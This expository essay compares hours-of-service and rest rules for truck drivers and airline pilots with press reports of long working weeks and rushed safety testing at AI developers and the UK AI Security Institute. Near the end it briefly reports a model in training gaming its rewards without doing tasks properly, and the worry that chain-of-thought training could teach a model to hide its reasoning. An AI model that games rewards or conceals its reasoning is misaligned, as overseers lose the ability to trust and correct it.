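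Neither program has started in full. FMCSA (2026) announced on August 27 that it had finished trial runs with nine drivers in each program and planned to launch both in 2027 with 256 drivers each. The Trucker's *Rethinking the clock* reports that the agency published its data collection plans in October and will take comments until December 7. The current limits still apply to all other drivers.

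A pause would solve the problem of the 600-mile day. With a three-hour pause, the driver who lost four hours at the dock could use all 11 driving hours and keep to 55 mph. But he would finish 15.5 hours after starting work, and the rule would let him drive as late as 17 hours after starting. If he got up an hour before work and drove until that limit, he would have been awake for 18 hours, long enough for his driving to suffer, judging by Dawson and Reid's comparison with alcohol. After 10 hours off, he would start work three hours later than the day before. Several such days in a row would push his driving into the night, which was one of the problems with the rules before 2003. A driver who slept in his cab during the pause would be better off than one who helped to unload, but the program would allow either.

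The programs are better designed than the before-and-after comparison of 2020. Researchers will compare the same drivers under the current rules and the looser ones, using the vigilance test, wrist-worn activity monitors and data from the trucks. This should show whether the drivers sleep less or respond more slowly under the looser rules, but there will be far too few crashes to show whether they crash more. At the rate in the earlier study of 11 carriers, 256 drivers would have about 30 crashes of all kinds in four months. Participants must also be volunteers from companies with good safety records, who may cope better with a longer day than other drivers.

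How warehouses would respond is the hardest effect to test. FMCSA left the pause out of its 2020 rule after commenters warned that companies and their customers could pressure drivers to use it for the companies' convenience. *OOIDA backs hours-of-service provisions, but says drivers must be in charge* (Land Line, 2026) reports that the owner-operators' association supports both programs but shares that worry about the pause. FMCSA says it will monitor warehouses during the program, but a warehouse that sees a few participating drivers a year has no reason to change how it works. If every driver could stop the clock for three hours, the warehouse could keep them all waiting longer.

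## Pilots' duty and rest rules in operation

Part 117, the federal rule for American airline pilots, sets limits that vary with the time of day, unlike the rule for truck drivers, who may drive for 11 hours whenever they start. Congress ordered Part 117 in 2010, after the Colgan crash, and it took effect in January 2014. An attempt at reform in the 1990s had failed, largely because airlines objected to the cost, according to the Flight Safety Foundation.

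### How Part 117 works

Before 2014, pilots could in effect work for up to 16 hours at any time of day. The rules provided for nine hours of rest, but airlines regularly cut this short, and pilots spent part of it traveling to and from hotels. The FAA's final rule, *Flightcrew Member Duty and Rest Requirements* (2012), gives this as one reason for changing the rules.

Part 117 limits the flight duty period, which runs from the time a pilot has to report until the aircraft parks after the last flight. The limit is shorter at night, because of the circadian low, and on days with many flights, because takeoffs and landings are the most demanding part of the job. For a crew without relief pilots, it ranges from nine to 14 hours. Within that period, pilots can spend at most eight or nine hours flying, depending on when they start.

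Before each duty period, airlines must give pilots 10 hours off, including a chance to sleep for eight. The 10 hours begin when the airline releases the pilot, so they include travel to and from the hotel. If the hotel is 75 minutes from the airport, 10 hours is not enough, because travel leaves only 7.5 hours. Pilots must also get 30 consecutive hours off every seven days, up from 24. eCFR's *§ 117.23 Cumulative limitations* adds caps of 100 flying hours in any 672 hours (four weeks) and 1,000 in any 365 days.

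Jet lag complicates the limits because the table uses the time in the zone to which the pilot's body has adjusted. According to ALPA's *Guide to Part 117 Flight-Time Limitations and Rest Requirements* (2019), a handbook from the largest pilots' union, a pilot counts as adjusted after 72 hours in a region or 36 consecutive hours off duty. Until then, the pilot's limit may be 30 minutes shorter.

### A roster within the limits

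The roster below applies eCFR's *Table B to Part 117* to a pilot who has not changed time zones. The last column assumes that he gets up 90 minutes before reporting on Monday and Tuesday, at 07:30 on Wednesday and at 10:00 on Thursday, and does not nap.

| Day | Reports at | Flights | Longest duty period | Latest finish | Hours awake by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 06:30 | 4 | 12 hours | 18:30 | 13.5 |
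| Tuesday | 05:15 | 5 | 11.5 hours | 16:45 | 13 |
| Wednesday | 13:30 | 3 | 12 hours | 01:30 | 18 |
| Thursday | 17:00 | 2 | 12 hours | 05:00 | 19 |

All four duty periods are legal, but two of them could leave the pilot quite fatigued. On Monday he has at least 10 hours off. To sleep for eight hours before getting up at 03:45, though, he would have to be asleep by 19:45, little more than an hour after parking the airplane. On Thursday he may land shortly before 05:00, near his circadian low, after about 19 hours awake. An afternoon nap would help, but no rule can ensure that he takes one.

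The table's limits also jump between time bands. A pilot with four flights who reports at 04:59 can work for 10 hours, but one who reports a minute later can work for 12. Any table with time bands has this problem, and it gives an airline that wants long duty periods a reason to schedule many reports at 05:00.

Part 117 would not have made the Colgan crew's duty period illegal. AIN's *NRC Study on Pilot Commuting Calls for More Study* (2011) notes that the pilots had to report at 13:30. Part 117's table would have let them work until 01:30 on a schedule of up to four flights, more than three hours after they crashed.

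### Declaring oneself unfit

Before every flight, each pilot must sign a statement that he is fit for duty. If he is too tired to fly safely, he must say so, and the airline may not let him continue. The FAA had proposed that airlines assess pilots for fatigue and that staff report tired colleagues. It dropped both proposals because airlines have no objective test for fatigue.

The rule therefore relies on pilots to judge their own fatigue. Boeing and a union of business-jet pilots objected that tired people do this badly. The FAA replied that fatigue training would teach pilots to do it better. That seems optimistic, given how poorly people judged their own alertness in the laboratory.

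Pilots may also have reasons not to admit they are tired. Three pilots' groups asked the FAA to forbid airlines from punishing those who report fatigue. The FAA refused, saying an airline may investigate why a pilot is tired and act if it was his own fault. This is fair to an airline whose pilot spent his rest period at a second job, but a pilot who slept badly in a noisy hotel may worry that the airline won't believe him, and sign that he is fit to fly anyway. In a survey the FAA cited, 22% of pilots at large operators in Alaska said they decided to fly while fatigued weekly or monthly.

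### Why the rule leaves out cargo pilots

The FAA had proposed a single rule for passenger and cargo airlines because the causes of fatigue are the same in both, but the final rule made compliance voluntary for cargo-only airlines. The agency estimated that covering them would cost $306 million, while preventing one fatal cargo crash would be worth $20 million to $33 million, depending on the number of crew on board. By these estimates, covering cargo airlines would have had to prevent roughly 10 to 15 fatal crashes in about a decade to pay for itself.

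The Independent Pilots Association, a cargo pilots' union, sued the FAA. While preparing its defense, the agency found errors in its cost estimates and asked a government research center to redo them. The corrected analysis, FAA's *Flightcrew Member Duty and Rest Requirements* (2014), further weakened the case for including cargo, with costs of $452 million and benefits of $3 million to $10 million.

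The passenger rule did not clearly pass the same test. The FAA estimated its cost at $390 million and its benefits at $376 million in the base case and $716 million in the high case. It argued that unquantified benefits made up the base-case shortfall. That argument is plausible for a gap of $14 million, but not for one of more than $440 million.

*FAA Rejects Call to Expand Rest Rule to Cargo Operators* (Occupational Health & Safety, 2012) quotes the union's president, Robert Travis, as saying that Congress had not meant the agency to address fatigue "only if the price-is-right". The unions pointed out that the 2010 law told the FAA to rely on the best available science and listed 12 factors to consider, none of which was cost. The FAA answered that the last item on the list was any other matter the agency considered appropriate, and that the Supreme Court had let another agency weigh costs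 under a law that did not mention them. The FAA's reading of the law seems reasonable.

The benefits in its analysis are small mainly because a cargo crash kills fewer people, and the value of a prevented crash apparently leaves out anyone on the ground. The analysis does not show that cargo pilots are less fatigued. The NTSB's Deborah Hersman objected in ISHN's *FAA issues new rules to prevent pilot fatigue* (2011) that "a tired pilot is a tired pilot", whatever the airplane is carrying. Cargo airlines replied that their pilots fly fewer hours in total and can often sleep in good facilities while workers sort the packages. But their pilots also do much of their flying at night. The NTSB did blame fatigue in the crashes at Guantanamo Bay and Birmingham, which both involved cargo flights.

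### The study of commuting

Part 117 limits the duty an airline can assign a pilot but not how far the pilot commutes. Congress had asked for a study of commuting, which the National Research Council published in July 2011. AIN reports that the council's committee found no systematic data on how far pilots commuted, how they traveled or how well they slept on the way. The committee concluded that there was too little evidence to justify regulating commutes, and asked the FAA to pay for a study that would track the sleep of a large random sample of pilots.

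Data were lacking partly because many airlines didn't provide them. *Many Airlines Go Radio Silent on Pilot Fatigue* (Lieberman, 2011) reports that the committee wrote to 84 airlines and 33 replied, some incompletely. The committee blamed the low response on its own short deadline, while a former inspector general of the Department of Transportation said the airlines didn't want to know. Both explanations are plausible. Of the six airlines that said whether commuting made pilots unfit to fly, three said it never did so significantly and three said it could be a problem.

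The committee had a good reason not to recommend a limit on commuting distance, because a pilot who flies in from another state the day before and sleeps in a hotel may arrive better rested than one who lives nearby and has a newborn baby. The committee advised pilots to sleep for at least six hours before reporting and to be awake for no more than about 16 hours by the end of duty. Wednesday and Thursday in the roster above break the second guideline even without a commute.

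### Whether the rule has reduced fatigue

Fatal crashes are too rare to show whether Part 117 works. After the Colgan crash, American passenger airlines had no crash with heavy loss of life in the nearly five years before the rule took effect. They had none in the next 11 years, until an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington in January 2025. If fatigue had been causing one major crash every ten years and the rule halved that rate, it would take many decades of records to detect the change.

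The FAA's case for shorter duty periods relied partly on older accidents. In a 2003 study, Jeffrey Goode compared the duty periods of pilots who had accidents with those of pilots in general. Duty periods of 10 to 12 hours were 1.7 times as common among the accident pilots, and those of 13 hours or more were over five and a half times as common. The comparison includes uneventful flights, but very long duty periods are unusual, so the higher figure probably rests on only a few accidents. Bad weather could also explain part of the link, because it can both delay a crew and make its landing more dangerous.

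Researchers can measure how much pilots sleep and how quickly they respond. Arsintescu (2019) followed 44 airline pilots for 34 days, using sleep diaries and wrist-worn activity monitors. The pilots flew five days of mid-morning flights, then four days each of early flights, busy midday flights and flights that landed after midnight, with three or four days of rest between blocks. Because every pilot flew all four schedules, the study can compare each pilot's sleep across them and show which ones reduced it. It does not compare these schedules with those flown under the rules before 2014.

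Studies of fatigue under Part 117 are scarce, especially on short flights, because researchers have concentrated on jet lag. A NASA team has since tried to fill the gap by sending volunteers an iPod with a five-minute version of the vigilance test, according to ALPA's *NASA Study Highlights Short-Haul Pilot Fatigue Issues* (2026). Pilots were asked to take the test before and after duty and before the descent on each flight. The app also asked about sleep, workload and problems such as noisy hotels. Testing pilots just before the descent is a good idea because a slow response matters most during landing. But pilots who are worried about fatigue may be more likely to volunteer, and NASA has no matching measurements from before 2014.

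Surveys and union reports don't fill the gap. Rudari, Johnson and colleagues surveyed pilots for *Pilot Perceptions on Impact of Crew Rest Regulations on Safety and Fatigue* in March and April 2014, when the rule was only a few months old. ALPA's *A Decade of FAR Part 117* (2024) quotes a description of the rule as a "tremendous success", while its *Advancing Fatigue Management Through Science and Data* (2026) says that many pilots feel fatigued well before they reach the limits. Both could be true, but ALPA is not neutral, because it wants stronger protections.

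Airlines also collect fatigue reports from their crews, but the number of reports is hard to interpret. If it rises after a new rule, pilots may be more tired, or they may have become more willing to report.

Computer models of alertness also provide evidence. A typical model uses the times when a person slept to calculate how their need for sleep rises and falls. It then adds the daily rhythm of the body clock and predicts their alertness at each hour of a roster. In the FAA's modeling, performance got much worse after a third consecutive night of flying. The modeling also suggested that a two-hour chance to sleep during each night could sustain pilots for five nights, so the rule allows five consecutive nights only with such breaks.

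These predictions depend on assumptions that experts dispute. The sleep scientist Steven Hursh said his model counted sleep in an airplane bunk as 66% to 80% of normal sleep, so five hours in a bunk would count as 3.3 to four hours in a bed. A Dutch report was more cautious about sleep on airplanes, and the FAA followed it in defining which seats and bunks count as places to rest. A model also can't detect whether a particular pilot slept at all. It would be circular to test Part 117 by running legal rosters through the models used to help set its limits.

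The cargo exclusion could have provided a better test. Researchers could have measured sleep and lapses among passenger and cargo pilots before and after January 2014, and checked whether the passenger pilots improved more. Scott and colleagues used this method to study electronic logs in trucks. Cargo pilots fly more at night, but that would matter less when comparing changes over time. No such study seems to exist, and it is too late to collect the earlier measurements. Part 117 probably prevents some of the worst rosters, because it bans 16-hour duty periods at night, but nobody has measured how much it has reduced fatigue overall.

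### IndiGo and the cost of having no spare pilots

India's experience shows that a stricter rest rule can disrupt an airline with little slack. The country's aviation regulator, the Directorate General of Civil Aviation (DGCA), raised pilots' weekly rest from 36 hours to 48. According to AirInsight, the new rules also limit pilots to two landings between midnight and 06:00 and two consecutive nights of duty. The DGCA consulted the airlines and introduced the changes in two phases, in July and November 2025.

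The changes have a large effect on a tight roster. A week has 168 hours, so the new rest period cuts the time in which a pilot can work from 132 hours to 120. An airline that had scheduled its pilots up to the old limit would need 10% more of them to fly the same schedule. The cap on landings could have an even larger effect on night flights. A crew that used to make four landings after midnight can now make two, so the airline needs a second crew for the other two.

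IndiGo, India's largest airline, had assured the government that it would comply and was ready for its winter schedule, according to a government answer to Parliament. It later admitted it had misjudged how many pilots the second phase would require. From December 3 to 5, 2025, it canceled 2,507 flights and delayed 1,852, the Asia Insurance Post reports.

The government then exempted IndiGo, which had failed to prepare for the new limits, from part of them until February 10, 2026. Wolters Kluwer's *When Competition Failed Its Stress Test* reports that the Airline Pilots' Association of India objected, saying the DGCA had agreed on November 24 not to grant any exemption for commercial reasons. The government had few good options when it granted the exemption, since thousands of passengers were stranded and IndiGo could not train new captains in a week.

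A committee of inquiry blamed IndiGo's "over-optimisation" of its operations, poor preparation, weak management and deficient software. According to News On AIR (2026), the public broadcaster's news service, the committee found that the airline had focused on getting the most out of its crews and aircraft, leaving very little reserve in the rosters. FlightGlobal adds that IndiGo had designed rosters to maximize duty periods and increasingly relied on flying crews as passengers to where it needed them. This works well on a normal day, but one late crew can delay several flights when nobody is on standby.

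The fines were small, totaling 222 million rupees (roughly $2.5 million), according to Business Today's *IndiGo flight disruptions* (2026). Most of this was a charge of 3 million rupees a day for breaking the new rules from December 5 to February 10, about the period of the exemption. IndiGo runs more than 2,000 flights a day, so the charge came to less than $20 a flight. An airline could reasonably conclude that being short of pilots and paying the fine is cheaper than keeping enough in reserve, though IndiGo also lost money and customers. Deccan Herald's *IndiGo fined Rs 22.2 crore by DGCA for mass flight disruptions* adds that the regulator demanded a bank guarantee of 500 million rupees to ensure the airline complied in future.

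The committee also criticized the software, so thin reserves were not the only cause. But other Indian airlines had to follow the same rules and had no comparable collapse, and Wolters Kluwer notes that SpiceJet added 100 flights for stranded passengers. SpiceJet is a much smaller airline, so it may have adapted more easily. The comparison still suggests that the new limits were workable for an airline with enough spare crew.

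The government ordered IndiGo to add reserve crew. IndiGo said that on February 10, when the exemption was due to end, it would need 2,280 captains and have 2,400, a reserve of about 5%, and need 2,050 first officers and have 2,240, a reserve of about 9% (PuneNow, 2026). These are the airline's own figures, and it can increase the reserve without adding pilots by planning fewer flights. The figures also don't show how rested the pilots are.

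### Tenerife and the pressure of a deadline

A duty limit can also make a pilot hurry, much as a truck driver may speed to beat the 14-hour clock. The best-known example is the deadliest accident in aviation history, the collision of two Boeing 747s on the Spanish island of Tenerife on March 27, 1977, which killed 583 people. Both airplanes had been forced to divert there by a bomb at Las Palmas. After a long wait, the KLM captain began to take off in thickening cloud without clearance, while the Pan Am airplane was still on the runway.

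The Netherlands had recently tightened its duty rules. FAA's *Boeing 747-206B and Boeing 747-121*, a case study of the accident, explains that Dutch captains used to have wide discretion to extend a crew's hours. The new rules removed that discretion, and the authorities could prosecute a captain who exceeded the limit. The limit had also become too complicated to calculate in the cockpit. During the wait, the KLM captain radioed his company's office in Amsterdam, which told him that he would probably stay within the limit if he took off by a certain time. The company would send a message to Las Palmas if there was any risk of exceeding it.

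The official report by Spain's Secretary of Civil Aviation, *Secretary of Aviation Report On Tenerife Crash* (1978), says the fundamental cause was the captain's own actions, including taking off without clearance and dismissing the flight engineer's question about whether the runway was clear. It lists the duty limit among factors that "possibly contributed", a more cautious assessment than many retellings give. The report suggests that the limit added to the captain's tension, because waiting for better visibility might have meant exceeding the limit and abandoning the flight.

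The cockpit recording partly supports this, since investigators heard anxiety about the time remaining. But the captain might have hurried even without a duty limit, because the weather also gave him a reason to leave quickly. Two radio messages also overlapped, which made the tower's instruction to wait harder to hear. The report's conclusions do not mention fatigue, so if the limit contributed, it did so by putting time pressure on a crew that may have been alert enough to fly.

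Part 117 gives crews more flexibility than the Dutch rules did. An airline can extend a duty period by up to two hours when something unforeseen happens, with a 30-minute buffer for minor delays. A captain facing a closing fog bank therefore has less reason to rush. But the extra time comes at the end of the duty period, when the crew is likely to be most tired. On Thursday's roster, the pilot could keep working until 07:00, after 21 hours awake.

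## Reported working hours at AI developers and testing institutes

No public records of working hours for the people who build and test AI models are comparable to the rosters and logbooks that show roughly how long pilots and truck drivers work. American employers don't have to record the hours of salaried professionals who are exempt from overtime pay. Asia Business Daily's *AI Is Said to Boost Work Efficiency* notes that federal law sets no general cap on daily or weekly hours for anyone aged 16 or over. The evidence therefore comes almost entirely from press reports, and most of the workers in them are unnamed.

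### Ninety-hour sprints

The BBC published the most detailed of these reports on August 10, 2026, based on interviews with current and former workers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. Workers at OpenAI and Anthropic said that sprints, periods of intense work before a release, could last for weeks, and that people sometimes worked more than 90 hours in seven days. Ninety hours over seven days averages nearly 13 hours a day.

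Other outlets worded this claim slightly differently. TechSpot's wording suggests that every week of a sprint could exceed 90 hours. Asia Business Daily reports the length of the sprints and the 90-hour weeks as separate facts, so a long sprint might include only one such week. This second reading is safer because it claims less. A six-week sprint would total 540 hours if every week were 90 hours, but 415 if one week were 90 hours and the other five were 65.

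A former technical employee of OpenAI, who left in 2025, told the BBC that they worked at least 70 hours most weeks. They now work 50 to 60 hours a week at another AI company, except during sprints. This is only one person's experience, but the comparison is useful because any exaggeration probably applies to both jobs. According to TechSpot, the same person described weekends spent catching up or checking that nothing had broken, regular "crisis meetings", and harsh performance reviews that could lead to sudden layoffs. Such reviews can keep people working late even if no manager asks them to.

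One current and one former Meta employee said the company had moved people onto urgent AI projects with little warning, which workers called being "drafted". They described working late nights and weekends, and feeling on call even when they were not working. Waiting for a message at night can disrupt sleep without adding to working hours.

Amin Shali's account of working at Google, which he left in May 2026, is unusually useful because he gave his name and talked about sleep. He said Google had shifted processors and memory to AI projects, which made its internal engineering systems fail more often, and engineers often had to work through the night as a result. His sleep and health improved after he left. People often feel better after leaving a stressful job, so this doesn't prove that night work was the cause. But his account suggests that the AI race can lengthen the hours of engineers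 who never work on a model launch.

OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond to the BBC, and Meta and Google declined to comment. Companies often ignore such requests, so this is not evidence for or against the claims. Digital Trends' *Tech giants are gaga over AI* notes that an OpenAI policy paper proposed incentives for trials of a 32-hour or four-day week. The former employee said OpenAI had not tried a four-day week itself while they worked there.

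The BBC's figures may be higher than a typical worker's hours for two reasons. An engineer who goes home at six has little reason to talk to a reporter about overwork. People also tend to overestimate long weeks. In 1994, John Robinson and Ann Bostrom compared Americans' estimates of their weekly hours with their time diaries, and found the largest gaps among those who claimed the longest weeks. Someone who reports 90 hours may have worked 75. The BBC's report is good evidence that very long sprints happen at OpenAI and Anthropic, but it doesn't show how many of their employees work them or how often.

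### Earlier reports of long weeks

In early 2025, the New York Times obtained a memo from Google co-founder Sergey Brin to the staff developing the company's Gemini models. According to El Cronista, an Argentine business newspaper, he asked them to increase their hours to 60 a week, which he called the "sweet spot" of productivity. His request implies that many of them were working less. The records of British munitions workers cast some doubt on his claim about productivity, though they come from factory work.

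That summer, Nolan (2025), in *Some Silicon Valley AI startups are asking employees to adopt China’s outlawed*, described start-ups that expected employees to work from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m., six days a week. This schedule, known as "996", comes to 72 hours a week, or 66 if people take an hour a day for meals. Two weeks later, Orosz (2025), in *The Pulse #142*, a newsletter for software engineers, wrote that weeks of 80 hours or more were becoming the norm across AI start-ups.

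A few examples are enough to support Nolan's claim about some start-ups. Orosz's claim about a norm would require a survey, because the press covers start-ups that demand 72 hours but not those with ordinary hours. Many AI start-ups also build products on other companies' models, so their hours are weak evidence of how long people work when they develop or test the most advanced models.

In October 2025, the Wall Street Journal's *AI workers are putting in 100-hour weeks in tech arms race* (Olson and Bobrowsky, 2025) reported that top researchers and executives at the largest developers were regularly working 80 to 100 hours a week. Several researchers compared the situation to war. When PYMNTS repeated the story, its headline, *100-Hour Workweeks Become the Norm for AI Teams*, extended these hours from a small elite to whole teams, and its text changed "several" researchers to "many".

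Josh Batson of Anthropic, a researcher named in the Journal article, spoke of trying to "speedrun 20 years of scientific progress in two years" and called AI the most interesting scientific question in the world. Some of the people in the article had become multimillionaires, though several said they had no time to enjoy the money. Such people have unusual reasons to work long hours and more freedom than most to set their own, so their hours are a poor guide to those of an ordinary engineer or safety tester.

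Such hours are also hard to count. Olson and Bobrowsky write that Batson no longer has time for social media and gets a similar thrill from reading colleagues' theories on Anthropic's internal messaging system. One person might count an evening of this as work and another as leisure, so they could report very different hours for the same routine.

In his essay *Reflections on OpenAI*, Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who left the company in 2025, described the launch of Codex, a programming tool that his team built in seven weeks. He wrote that he worked most weekends and worked until 11 or midnight on most nights, woke at 5:30 with a newborn baby, and went back to the office at 7. That left him at most 6.5 hours in bed, though he woke that early because of the baby, not work. His account is better evidence than an anonymous quotation because he signed it, gave clock times, and wrote warmly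 about the company, so he had no obvious reason to make it look bad.

Wired reported in June 2025 that many OpenAI employees were working 80 hours a week and that the company would largely shut down for a week to let staff recharge. Meta was trying to hire away OpenAI's researchers that month, so the week off may also have been meant to keep them from leaving.

| Reported hours per week | Whose hours | Source | What it supports |
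|---|---|---|---|
| More than 90, in some sprint weeks | Some staff at OpenAI and Anthropic | Workers who spoke to the BBC, 2026 | Such weeks happen; how often is unknown |
| At least 70, in most weeks | One former OpenAI employee | The same report | One person's usual week, from memory |
| 80 to 100, regularly | Top researchers and executives at the largest developers | Olson and Bobrowsky | Very long hours among a small elite |
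| 80 or more | Staff of AI start-ups | Orosz | A trend, but not how widespread it is |
| 72 | Staff of some AI start-ups | Nolan | What employers expect, not hours worked |
| 60 | Google's Gemini staff | Brin's memo, from El Cronista | What Brin asked for, not hours worked |

### Stress leave at the UK AI Security Institute

Few of these reports cover safety testers. The main exception is a Financial Times article of September 22, 2026, partly about the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, sometimes before release. According to a summary by the South Korean broadcaster SBS News, *AI 기업, 우리 목숨 걸고 도박"…안전 우려에 떠나는 연구원들*, several AISI employees had gone on sick leave because of stress and were receiving counseling. The newspaper's sources attributed the stress to tight schedules for testing unreleased models and to alarm at how quickly AI was spreading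 and improving. They said staff were suffering from burnout and low morale.

According to Babel's Ukrainian summary of the *FT* article, four people linked the employees' condition to the testing deadlines. Four sources are a reasonable basis for saying the deadlines caused strain. But the summaries don't give working hours for anyone at AISI or the number of its staff who were on leave.

Most of the people in the article seem to have been distressed about the technology rather than tired from long hours. A Google DeepMind employee said that making AI safer felt like an impossible mission. The employee recalled a dispute in April over the US Defense Department's use of Google's models for classified military work, and said that many people were quitting or taking sick leave for their mental health. Some felt they were losing control or building something harmful. A former AISI researcher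 said that specialists in cybersecurity and biochemistry were especially alarmed by what the newest models could do.

The resignations in the article are even weaker evidence of fatigue. SBS News reports that over two years, more than 12 senior researchers had left OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind after raising safety concerns. One of them, Jacob Coxon, accused Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives when he left Anthropic in September 2026. He was objecting to what the companies were doing, and someone who worked 40 hours a week could make the same objection.

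Hieu Pham, who left OpenAI in 2026 and returned to Vietnam, has described burnout. He said that building something extremely intelligent had taken a toll, and that the decline in mental health was real, miserable, frightening and dangerous. His account is harder to classify because he may have been describing exhaustion, fear of what he was building, or both. It is strong evidence that he suffered, but it doesn't include how long he worked or slept.

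AI safety work can also be distressing because of its content. Members of a "red team" pose as malicious users and try to get a model to produce harmful material. *When Testing AI Tests Us*, a paper on their mental health, argues that this can harm them in ways specific to the work, and that employers should treat their unmet needs as a workplace safety issue. A tester who spends six hours a day trying to get a model to describe abuse may need help even if he never works overtime.

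Distress and tiredness can still worsen each other. A researcher who lies awake worrying about a model arrives at work short of sleep, whatever her hours. A strong belief in the work's importance may also lengthen those hours by making it hard to justify an evening off. Kommersant's *Сотрудники ИИ-компаний жалуются на стресс из-за психологического давления*, a Russian summary, quotes a former AISI employee as saying that the belief that one is working on the world's most important problem can lead to a very stressful and sometimes toxic culture.

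Kommersant adds at the end of its article that the main burden on staff comes both from the scale of their responsibility and from a conflict between the speed of development and the time for testing. It does not attribute this to the Financial Times or anyone else, so it is best read as the newspaper's own opinion. The argument is plausible, especially the point that the absence of experienced testers reduces the capacity for independent testing. If several people are on leave and release dates stay the same, their colleagues have to take on more work or do less testing.

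### Less time to test new models

Complaints about rushed testing go back at least to 2024. In July that year, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed the safety tests of its GPT-4o model into about a week to meet a launch date in May. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. In September 2024, the Wall Street Journal reported that safety staff had worked 20-hour days before the launch and had no time to double-check their results.

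The Journal's claim that safety staff worked 20-hour days is the closest thing to a public figure for their hours, and it is extreme. It came from unnamed people, and it's unclear how many employees worked such days or for how many days in a row. OpenAI admitted that the launch was stressful, which gives the claim some support but doesn't confirm the hours.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave staff and outside testers to assess its newest models from months to days. One person who had tested GPT-4, released in 2023, said that they had been given six months and that testers found some dangerous capabilities only after two months. OpenAI said it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them. The same month METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wrote that it had tested OpenAI's o3 model in a relatively short time.

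OpenAI's explanation is reasonable but incomplete. A computer can run thousands of test questions overnight, but someone still has to decide what to test and investigate odd results. A capability that took two months to find by hand in GPT-4 may also be one that nobody would have thought to test for automatically.

A shorter testing period does not show that the testers worked longer hours. Suppose ten people have 2,000 hours of testing to do, which takes five weeks at 40 hours a week each. If they have only three weeks, they could each work about 67 hours a week, which would tire them. They could also keep to 40 hours and drop 40% of the tests, making the testing less thorough, or do all the tests in 40-hour weeks if seven colleagues have time to help. Reports of shortened testing rarely make clear which of these happened, and a team could easily do some of each.

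The September 2026 article suggests that tight schedules remain a problem, at least at AISI. Outside testers have even less control over the timetable than a company's own staff, because the developer decides when the model is ready and when to release it. If the model arrives a week late and the launch date doesn't move, the testers have one week less to test it.

Babel reports that on September 13 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX AI backed the idea of slowing development of the most powerful models, but had no specific plan for doing it. It was also unclear how anyone would check compliance, or how the companies could coordinate without breaking competition law. Slower development would relieve testers only if companies used the extra time for testing. They could instead use it to train a larger model and leave the testing period as short as before.

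### Data that companies could publish

There are no public measurements of how many hours whole teams work, how much they sleep during a sprint, or how either differs between the engineers who build a model and the people who test it. No developer seems to have published these figures, and there appears to be no representative survey of AI developers' staff. Public denials of long hours from employees are also hard to find, though people who work ordinary hours have little reason to say so publicly.

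Companies already have time-stamped records of door badge use, log-ins and code submissions. A developer could use them to publish the share of each team active for more than 12 hours a day in the month before a launch. Such records have gaps, as the Colgan captain's log-ins did. They would not show the evening hours a tester spends reading results on paper, for example.

AISI should find it easier to produce figures, because British employers must keep records showing that they comply with the legal limit on working time. The limit for most employees is an average of 48 hours a week unless they agree in writing to work more. The institute could say how many of its testers have opted out and how long they worked before recent releases. Measuring sleep would require a separate study. NASA's method for airline pilots, a short vigilance test and a few questions about sleep on a handheld device,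 would probably work for software engineers too. Researchers could use it with the same people for two weeks before a launch and for two ordinary weeks some months later.

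## Whether launch crunches recreate the conditions seen in hazardous work

Nobody has published measurements of how much people sleep before a model launch, so any comparison with pilots or refinery operators has to be based on working conditions. In the worst cases in the older trades, people slept too little and did work that needed steady attention. Others could miss their mistakes, and the harm came quickly or was hard to undo. Employers often used long hours to make up for missing staff, and no outside rule stopped them. A launch crunch would be a serious worry if it met all six conditions, but might just be unpleasant if it met only two.

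### From 90 hours of work to hours of sleep

Workers at OpenAI and Anthropic described to the BBC working weeks that, at their longest, exceeded 90 hours. Over seven days, 90 hours is 12.9 hours of work a day, which leaves 11.1 for everything else. Over six days, it is 15 hours a day, which leaves nine.

The following estimate of sleep assumes that the 90 hours are accurate, fall evenly across the days and include lunch and dinner at the office. It also allows an hour a day for commuting, an hour for washing, dressing and breakfast, and an hour and a half for family, chores and winding down. That leaves 7.6 hours in bed on the seven-day schedule and 5.5 on the six-day one. Judging by the volunteers in the Pennsylvania experiment, the seven-day worker would sleep for about 6.5 hours and the six-day worker for about five.

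Under the Pennsylvania model, which counts hours awake beyond 15.8 a day, the seven-day worker would build up about four excess hours in a week. The six-day worker would build up about 16, or two-thirds as many as from missing one night's sleep. The six-day worker then has a day off, but one long night of sleep may not be enough to recover.

The estimate is sensitive to every assumption. If someone who reports 90 hours really works 75, even the six-day schedule leaves eight hours for bed. A parent who spends an extra hour and a half with a child each evening loses that much sleep. The calculation also covers only how much sleep a schedule allows, and people may sleep less. The operators at Texas City worked 12 hours a day, which by the same calculation left 8.5 hours for bed, yet the control board operator was sleeping five to six. Some people in a long sprint are therefore probably short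 of sleep, but a 90-hour week is not enough to establish that they are.

### Four jobs during a launch

The other conditions depend on the job. The table gives a rough judgment of three of them for four groups of staff.

| Job | Steady attention | Unchecked lapses | Fast or lasting harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers launching training runs | Needed for checking settings and watching a run | Possible for months | Usually reversible, at a cost |
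| Evaluators reading transcripts | Needed for hours at a time | Likely, given the volume | Slow, unless a release depends on the result |
| On-call security staff | Needed at any hour | Possible if one person can dismiss an alert | Possible within hours |
| Executives deciding on release | Matters less than judgment | Less likely where a board or safety committee reviews the decision | Depends on how the company releases the model |

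There is too little evidence to say whether any of these groups is short-staffed. None has a legal limit on working hours in the United States.

### Engineers and their settings

A tired engineer could easily get a setting wrong. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that several misconfigurations caused some training runs to use a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Anthropic tries to avoid this because it might teach a model to hide its reasoning. The company does not say who made the errors or when, so they are not evidence of fatigue.

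Unlike a pilot who stalls an airplane close to the ground, AI engineers can often undo a mistake. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that a model in training was finding ways to earn rewards without doing its tasks properly, so the company discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier saved copy.

Other errors last too long for tiredness to be the main explanation. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters were off from May 2025 to April 2026. According to ai.rud.is' blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier. An exhausted engineer might have made the original mistake, but a rested person could have found it during the next eleven months. A routine check that the filters were running would probably have helped more than extra rest.

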